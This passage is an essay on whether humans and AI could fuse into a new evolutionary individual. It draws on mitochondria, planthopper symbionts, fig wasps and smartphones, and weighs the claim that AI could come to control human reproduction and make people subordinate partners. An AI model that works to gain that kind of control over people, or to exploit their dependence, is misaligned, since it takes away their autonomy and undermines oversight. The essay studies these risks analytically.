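Rainey thinks businesses may already meet some of the conditions for a transition, because they are separate organisations that differ and compete. They do not ordinarily have offspring, but AI could change this if a company's routines, accumulated knowledge, training methods and decision-making were stored in a portable system. Someone could then copy the system to a new place, where it would recruit people and run a company much like the first. Competition would favour the business-AI composites that copied themselves most reliably, and Rainey expects these companies would hire, train and keep people according to how well they followed the AI's routines.

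He credits the idea about business structures to the cognitive scientist Thore Schönfeldt. In *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, Schönfeldt agrees that it remains unclear how humans and replicating AI lineages would come under this kind of selection.

A further difficulty with the business example is that employees' children do not automatically join the company, so each new firm recruits from the surrounding population, much as young squid pick up luminous bacteria from the sea. The AI and its routines would form a lineage that did not include the humans. People might have to obey the AI to keep their jobs without evolving any dependence on it. That would be a form of subordination, and perhaps more likely than a true transition, since it needs only hiring and firing.

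It is also doubtful whether the companies would reproduce. Nejad Kourki (2025), in *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution*, argues that social groups typically grow or persist rather than reproduce, and that neither process builds complex adaptations the way reproduction does. A chain that opens a thousand branches under one owner has grown, but it would have reproduced if the branches became independent firms that differed from one another and founded firms of their own. Portable AI might make that easier, so Rainey's example is harder to dismiss than the usual comparison between a society and an organism.

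McShea (2023), in *Four reasons for scepticism about a human major transition in social individuality*, raised wider doubts about human groups. He noted that people belong to many overlapping groups, so societies lack clear boundaries, and that societies seldom produce daughter societies. People can also change occupations, whereas a liver cell never turns into a nerve cell. Finally, the parts of a new individual usually become simpler, as when the ancestors of mitochondria lost genes, and McShea knew of little evidence that humans have lost parts in this way. He called his judgements impressionistic and did not address whether a transition might be under way but incomplete.

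McShea was writing about societies, and Rainey agrees that people are very unlikely to become anything like a beehive, but two of McShea's points still apply to human-AI pairs. It is hard to say where a pair begins and ends, because one person may use several AI systems while one model serves millions of people, although Rainey's law would give each person a separate AI. McShea's point about the loss of parts also suggests a test, because if selection were acting on composites, people should gradually lose inherited abilities that their AI made unnecessary.

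Carmel (2023), in *Human societal development*, proposes the opposite hypothesis, that human society is already going through a transition. Over the past 12,000 years, the largest political unit has grown from hundreds of people to more than a billion, and the number of occupations from a handful to thousands. Carmel also argues that since the first Mesopotamian city-states, hardly any group has been able to break away and survive on its own. Nejad Kourki replies that members of a society can become inseparable without the society becoming able to reproduce. Similarly, people could become unable to live without AI and still not form a new evolutionary individual with it.

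### Which partner would be the organelle?

Rainey's warning about subordination depends on all the earlier steps. He writes in *Autogenic transitions in individuality* that the parts lost autonomy in every known transition, as genes did in chromosomes and cells did in bodies. Selection would also not depend on which part of a composite had made the other, so the fact that people created AI "would confer no protection". Whichever part was best placed to coordinate reproduction, development and information could take control, and humans might become essential but subordinate, like mitochondria.

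The last point is sound, but it only removes a reason for confidence and gives no reason to expect that AI would take control. The eukaryotic cell does not settle the question either, because humans would resemble both of its ancestors. They would resemble the host because a composite could reproduce only when people had children, and the mitochondrion because they would supply energy while something else handled the information.

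*Evolutionary Perspectives on Human-Artificial Intelligence Convergence* (Zybailov, Kosovsky and colleagues, 2024) likens brain-computer interfaces to endosymbiosis and describes mitochondria as a "technology" that improved the host cell's chances of survival. This implies that the human is the host and the AI the organelle. But the paper also describes the nucleus, the cell's control centre, as the same sort of technology, so the analogy would equally allow the new component to take command. The review, written partly with ChatGPT's help, offers no test for choosing between the two readings.

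Physical enclosure is one possible test of which partner is subordinate. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions* summarises a framework by the biologist Jacobus Boomsma, in which an organelle is entirely enclosed by its host cell and reproduces together with it. A brain implant could be enclosed by its host but would not reproduce with it, because a baby does not inherit a parent's implant. An AI in a data centre meets neither condition, and neither does a person who uses it. Enclosure is also a poor guide to power, since a device inside the skull could influence most of what a person decides.

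Control over reproduction is a better test because selection acts on it. If people can replace their AI and still raise children, while the AI persists only as long as people choose to copy it, the AI is the subordinate partner. This is roughly the situation today. People would be the subordinate partner if they needed an AI's approval to find a mate or support a family, and the AI could easily replace anyone who refused to cooperate. An AI could gain this power through laws and markets, long before any change in human genes.

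### A composite need not be one mind

Kurzweil and Musk hope for a single mind that includes AI, whereas Rainey asks whether humans and AI could reproduce as a unit. Shi (2026) distinguishes these two kinds of unity in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*. Many biological collectives are units of selection without having a mind, and a person's mind could become more closely integrated with an AI without the pair having joint descendants. Shi offers this distinction as a supplement to Rainey and Hochberg's account, not a refutation.

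Shi describes five levels of integration. The lowest is ordinary tool use. At the second, which Shi considers common today, AI organises information while the person keeps control of the goals. At the third, which Shi calls emerging, the person and AI develop stable routines in which each regularly responds to the other. At the fourth, they share a history of records and feedback that affects what both do later. At the fifth, they would jointly maintain and revise memories of events, and use them across many kinds of thinking. One sign would be that the person's recollections changed the AI's record, while what the AI retrieved changed how the person later remembered and reasoned. Nobody has shown that any human-AI pair has reached this level.

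A driver may be lost without a navigation app, even though the app is an external aid and not part of the driver's mind. Similarly, people could become the subordinate part of a composite without merging mentally with an AI, and without the AI wanting to dominate anyone. They might keep their own thoughts and plans while the system they depended on increasingly determined who had children.

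## What partners keep, and how far the biology applies to people and AI

Altman and Musk expect people who merge with AI to keep their own goals and gain the power to pursue them. Rainey expects the parts of any new individual to lose autonomy. Examples from nature support both views. The ancestor of the mitochondrion lost nearly all its genes, while figs and the wasps that pollinate them depend on each other completely but remain separate organisms.

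### What the mitochondrion lost

Human mitochondrial DNA still encodes 13 proteins, according to *Functional Mitochondria in Health and Disease* (Herst, Rowe and colleagues, 2017). The nucleus encodes about 1,500 others that work in mitochondria. All 13 belong to the machinery that releases energy from food, but the nucleus supplies about 85 per cent of that machinery's parts. The nucleus also supplies the enzymes that copy and repair mitochondrial DNA, so a mitochondrion cannot reproduce without the nucleus.

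Some of the missing genes moved to the nucleus. When bacteria died inside the early host, fragments of their DNA could end up in the host's chromosomes. A transferred gene was at first only a spare copy, but it could take over once the host could make the protein and send it back into the bacterium through import channels in the bacterium's membranes. Mutations could then destroy the bacterium's own copy without harm. *Subcellular proteomics reveals a blueprint for endosymbiont integration in trypanosomatid Angomonas deanei* lists these channels among the steps towards a true organelle, along with nuclear control over when the organelle divides. Other genes vanished because the host already had something that did the same job. Herst and colleagues cite an estimate that only 22 per cent of human mitochondrial proteins descend from the original bacterium.

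The nucleus contains a mixture of archaeal and bacterial genes, so it doesn't show that the archaeal host took control. Bateman (2020), in *Division of labour in a matrix, rather than phagocytosis or endosymbiosis*, describes a reconstruction of 434 gene groups in the last common ancestor of eukaryotes. It traced 121 groups to archaea and 234 to bacteria. The archaeal genes mostly handle DNA and protein-making, and the bacterial ones mostly run metabolism. Only 41 of the bacterial groups clearly came from the alphaproteobacteria, the mitochondrion's relatives, so the bacterial majority doesn't show that the mitochondrion took control either.

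Bateman uses these counts to support an unorthodox theory of how eukaryotes arose, and the newer analysis by Tobiasson and colleagues gives Asgard archaea a larger share. Whichever analysis is right, the mitochondrion depends on a nucleus that neither original partner had. Control of a human-AI composite might likewise end up in something new, such as records, rules and software that both people and machines had contributed to.

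### Conflict after absorption

Even mitochondria still have evolutionary interests separate from those of their hosts. A human cell contains between ten and several thousand copies of mitochondrial DNA, all inherited from the mother. Inheritance through one parent largely prevents rival lineages from competing inside the cell, but it also means that males do not pass on their mitochondria.

Many plants, for example, make both pollen and seeds, but their mitochondria usually travel only in the seeds. In a number of species, certain mitochondrial genes stop the plant from making working pollen. In a hypothetical case, a normal plant bears 100 seeds and fathers 100 more through its pollen. A mitochondrial mutation then abolishes the pollen, and the plant uses the saved resources to make 10 extra seeds. Mitochondria enter every seed the plant bears, while a given copy of a nuclear gene enters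 half the seeds the plant bears and half of those it fathers.

| | Seeds carrying the plant's mitochondria | Seeds carrying a given nuclear gene copy |
|---|---|---|
| Normal plant | 100 | 50 + 50 = 100 |
| Plant without pollen | 110 | 55 + 0 = 55 |

The mutation helps the mitochondria but nearly halves the reproductive success of nuclear genes. Selection on the nucleus therefore favours genes that restore pollen production, and biologists have found these restorer genes in many of these plants. The two genomes have been parts of one organism for well over a billion years and still gain from different outcomes.

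Lynch, Joshi and González-Casanova (2026), in *Coevolution of Codependent Hosts and Symbionts*, modelled how this kind of conflict resolves when neither partner can live alone. Each step towards cooperation by the symbiont raises the host's reproduction by a factor set by *α*, and each step towards selfishness raises the symbiont's success against its rivals inside the host by a factor set by *β*. There are *N* hosts with *K* symbionts in each, and *m* is the chance that a host receives a symbiont from outside in a given generation. When the host's own evolution has no effect on the outcome, cooperation wins if

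*N* > *βK* / (*α* − 2*mβ*).

With *α* equal to *β* and 100 symbionts per host, strictly vertical transmission requires more than 100 hosts. If *m* is 0.4, the threshold rises to 500. If *m* is 0.5 or above, no number of hosts is large enough. The number of hosts matters because in a small population chance outweighs selection among hosts, while selection among the symbionts inside them continues.

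Lynch and colleagues conclude that many inseparable partnerships may be stalemates, with the host no better off than before. They point out that nobody has shown that even the mitochondrion's host got an energy benefit from the union. Their model describes asexual microbes and gives no estimates for people, but it undercuts the common inference that partners who can't live apart must benefit from being together. If people one day could not live without AI, that alone would not show that they had gained from it.

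### Hosts that exploit their partners

The partner living inside the other often loses. The freshwater bacterium *Polynucleobacter* often lives inside *Euplotes*, a single-celled organism that takes in bacteria, discards them and replaces them with others. The bacteria appear to gain nothing, and UBC's *Hostage situation or harmony?* (2017) describes them as hostages. *Shining a Light on Exploitative Host Control in a Photosynthetic Endosymbiosis*, by Lowe, Minter and colleagues, reaches a similar conclusion about algae inside another single-celled host. More light made the partnership better for the host but worse for the algae, whereas it should have helped both if they had shared the gains.

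This has gone much further in insects. Planthoppers feed on plant sap, which is poor in nutrients, and rely on bacteria to supply what it lacks. *Convergent extreme reductive evolution in ancient planthopper symbioses* reports that one of these bacteria, *Vidania*, has a genome of only 50,141 base pairs in some planthoppers. That is less than half the size of the smallest bacterial genome previously known, and about three times that of human mitochondrial DNA.

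The genes that remain are mainly those the insect needs. *Stable nutritional endosymbiosis across cryptic diversity of a leafhopper species complex* examined leafhoppers in which two bacteria with reduced genomes make ten essential amino acids, eight by one and two by the other. Those genes have lasted a very long time because the insect needs them, but that need does not protect the bacterium permanently. *Contrasting Genomic Trajectories of Bartonellaceae Symbionts of Planthoppers* found that the ancient symbionts had often degenerated in planthoppers that had acquired a newer one.

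The shrinking of *Vidania* is the least encouraging precedent for Altman's hope that a merge would put both partners on one team. *Vidania* is on the planthopper's team in the sense that it can reproduce only if the insect does, but selection has kept its useful functions and let most of the rest decay.

### Figs and wasps

Dependence doesn't always lead to absorption. Licklider chose the fig and its wasp as his model of a partnership. Athreya, Czuppon and Gokhale (2025), in *The Evolution of Dependence and Cohesion in Incipient Endosymbioses*, use the same pair to distinguish dependence from reproducing as a unit, two properties that are easily confused. Figs and wasps depend heavily on each other, but each keeps its own genome and produces its own offspring.

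Each also has a reason to cheat. In many fig species, the female wasp gathers pollen, stores it in special pockets and spreads it over the flowers where she lays her eggs. This takes time and energy, and a wasp that skipped it could still lay eggs. Jandér and Herre (2010), in *Host sanctions and pollinator cheating in the fig tree–fig wasp mutualism*, tested what happens to such a wasp. Working near the Panama Canal, they opened nearly ripe figs and removed the male flowers before the female wasps emerged, so the wasps carried no pollen. They put one wasp, with or without pollen, into each fig on another tree, and counted the figs that ripened and the young wasps that came out.

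In *Ficus citrifolia*, figs entered by a pollen-free wasp were only 2.8 per cent as likely to ripen as pollinated ones, and those that did ripen produced 4.9 per cent as many young wasps. The cheat's success relative to an honest wasp was therefore

0.028 × 0.049 ≈ 0.0014,

or about 0.14 per cent. In *Ficus popenoei* the figure was 67 per cent. The two species whose wasps carry pollen without making any effort showed no sanctions at all, and among 2,151 of their wasps Jandér and Herre found none without pollen.

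Cheating was more common where sanctions were weaker. About 5 per cent of wild wasps arriving at *F. popenoei* carried no pollen, against roughly 0.5 per cent in the three species with stronger sanctions. The correlation is very strong but rests on four species, and nobody had shown that wasps inherit the failure to collect pollen. The trees probably drop unpollinated figs simply because seedless figs return little for the resources they use. However, *Fig abscission as a defense mechanism of Ficus trees against parasitism* notes that *Ficus microcarpa* does not drop more figs when cheating wasps are present.

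Sanctions also need to fall on the wasps that cheat. Several wasps usually enter each fig of *F. popenoei*, so a cheat can benefit from pollen that the others bring. Only about 7 per cent of its wasps are alone in their fig, compared with 52 per cent in *F. citrifolia*.

### Phones as parasites

In an article that ScienceAlert published, the philosopher Rachael Brown and the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks apply this kind of reasoning to smartphones, which they compare to head lice. They argue that phones began as useful tools, but that apps now take users' time, attention and personal information for the benefit of technology companies and advertisers. In ANU's *Smartphones*, Brown limits the claim to "at least some of the time".

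She argues that hosts need to be able to detect exploitation and respond to it. Phone users are poorly equipped to do either, because the exploitation is often hidden and they have handed over tasks such as memory and navigation. Brown and Brooks, in *The six-legged smart phone*, doubt that individual choice can fix this, because the companies know so much more than users do. They want collective limits, such as Australia's ban on social media for children.

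The philosopher Andy Clark gives the best reply. In 1998, he and David Chalmers proposed that external tools can become part of a person's mind. Slashdot's *Dumbphone Owners Have Lost Their Minds* quotes Clark as saying that "interference with my phone is like giving me some brain damage". He also called the fashion for simpler phones mostly a backward step. If Clark is right, a person who gives up a smartphone loses some mental ability, and comparing the phone to a louse badly understates what it does.

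But a phone can be part of someone's mind and still serve an advertiser. Clark's view makes Brown and Brooks's worry more serious, since a company would then have access to part of the user's thinking. The comparison with lice is weaker on a different point, because a parasite in the evolutionary sense reduces its host's reproductive success. Phones may harm things people care about, such as how they spend their evenings, without reducing the number of children they have.

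### Comparing people and AI with these cases

Four features help explain why these partnerships turned out so differently. Nobody has measured human-AI pairs this way, so the last row of the table is an inference from how companies supply AI today.

| Pair | Transmission | Can they separate? | What limits cheating? | Who holds the information needed to reproduce? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human cell and mitochondrion | Vertical, through the mother | No | The cell digests many faulty mitochondria | Almost all of it is in the nucleus |
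| Planthopper and *Vidania* | Vertical | The bacterium can't leave, but the insect may acquire another | Selection among insects | The insect has a full genome and the bacterium a remnant |
| Fig and wasp | Horizontal, as wasps fly to new trees | Neither species can reproduce without the other | Many trees drop unpollinated figs | Each has its own |
| Person and today's AI | Horizontal, from company to users | The person can, at a growing cost | Switching provider, and law | People have their genes and companies have the models |

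AI differs most clearly from the mitochondrion in how it is transmitted. A company can send one model to millions of unrelated users, and the model will not have fewer future copies if a user has no children. By the calculation for vertical and horizontal transmission, selection then does not protect users' reproduction. Of Rainey's three routes, only the one in which families copy their own AI would reliably make a system's future depend on theirs.

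Shapiro and Turner's models showed that horizontal spread can still favour helpful partners when hosts choose well. People do choose among AI products, but how much this helps depends on whether they can tell which product serves them best. Brown and Brooks's account of phones suggests that they often can't, and that they may keep choosing a product that holds their attention to their detriment.

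People can leave a partnership with AI now, but leaving may not remain easy. In the models of Athreya and colleagues, mutual dependence arises faster than joint reproduction in the early stages of an endosymbiosis, and joint reproduction may never become complete. They also describe the tubeworm *Riftia*, which cannot live without its bacteria, although the bacteria have a free-living stage. People could end up like *Riftia*, relying on an AI that doesn't rely on any one of them. Unlike a planthopper, though, people could at first relearn what they had lost.

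An individual user's sanctions are also much weaker than a fig tree's. A wasp that cheats *F. citrifolia* loses more than 99 per cent of its offspring, but a customer who leaves a service with 100 million subscribers, all paying the same amount, takes away one hundred-millionth of its revenue. Courts, regulators and organised groups of users can impose much larger penalties.

They would impose those costs on the company, which has no counterpart in the evolution of the cell. Nobody owned the mitochondrion's ancestor or decided which variants to copy next, whereas an AI company owns its system and decides which versions to continue. A human-AI pair therefore involves at least three sets of interests, and a system that served its maker perfectly could still exploit its users. The company also gives governments someone to regulate, which natural symbioses lack. A government can fine the company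 or require it to change the next version, without waiting for selection.

Nothing comparable to the transfer of mitochondrial genes has happened to people. When people hand over map-reading or memory to machines, information moves out of their heads, but they keep the genetic information they need to reproduce.

A partner can still influence reproduction without holding the host's genes. Hoffmann and Cooper (2024), in *Describing endosymbiont–host interactions within the parasitism–mutualism continuum*, discuss insect bacteria that spread by causing embryos to die. When an infected male mates with an uninfected female, many of her young die, which gives infected females an advantage over uninfected ones. A matchmaking AI could have a similar but milder effect if most people joined and it introduced its users only to each other. People who stayed out would struggle to find partners, and that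 harm would pressure them to join even if the AI did little for its users.

These features make today's AI much more like the smartphone than the mitochondrion. Absorption would require a long period of vertical transmission, which current products do not provide. Exploitation requires only dependence, weak sanctions and a maker whose interests differ from the user's, and all three can develop within a few years.

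### Evolutionary success and human values

By Darwinian standards, the mitochondrion's ancestor did extraordinarily well. Mitochondria have only 13 protein-coding genes in humans, but they are present in almost every human cell. *What's in a name?* points out that bacteria turned organelles persist in the vast majority of eukaryotes, including in habitats where bacteria could not have survived alone. It takes up a suggestion by the biologist Oborník that, from the bacterial point of view, humans are just "very sophisticated motile incubators for bacteria". The paper still finds an asymmetry between host and symbiont, because the genetic processes that made eukaryotes so diverse are eukaryotic.

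For people, this kind of success could coincide with the loss of nearly everything they care about. Human genes would thrive in a composite containing billions of healthy, fertile people who no longer chose their work, their partners or their governments. Individuals can also fare well without reproducing. A house cat, Musk's example of a tolerable future, can be safe and well fed but neutered, and many people today choose to have no children and are content with their lives.

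The bacterium had no plans or attachments to lose when its genes moved to the nucleus. Biologists can identify which genes it kept, and they can also ask what humans in a composite keep. But the answer would not show whether those humans were free or still living the lives they would have chosen.
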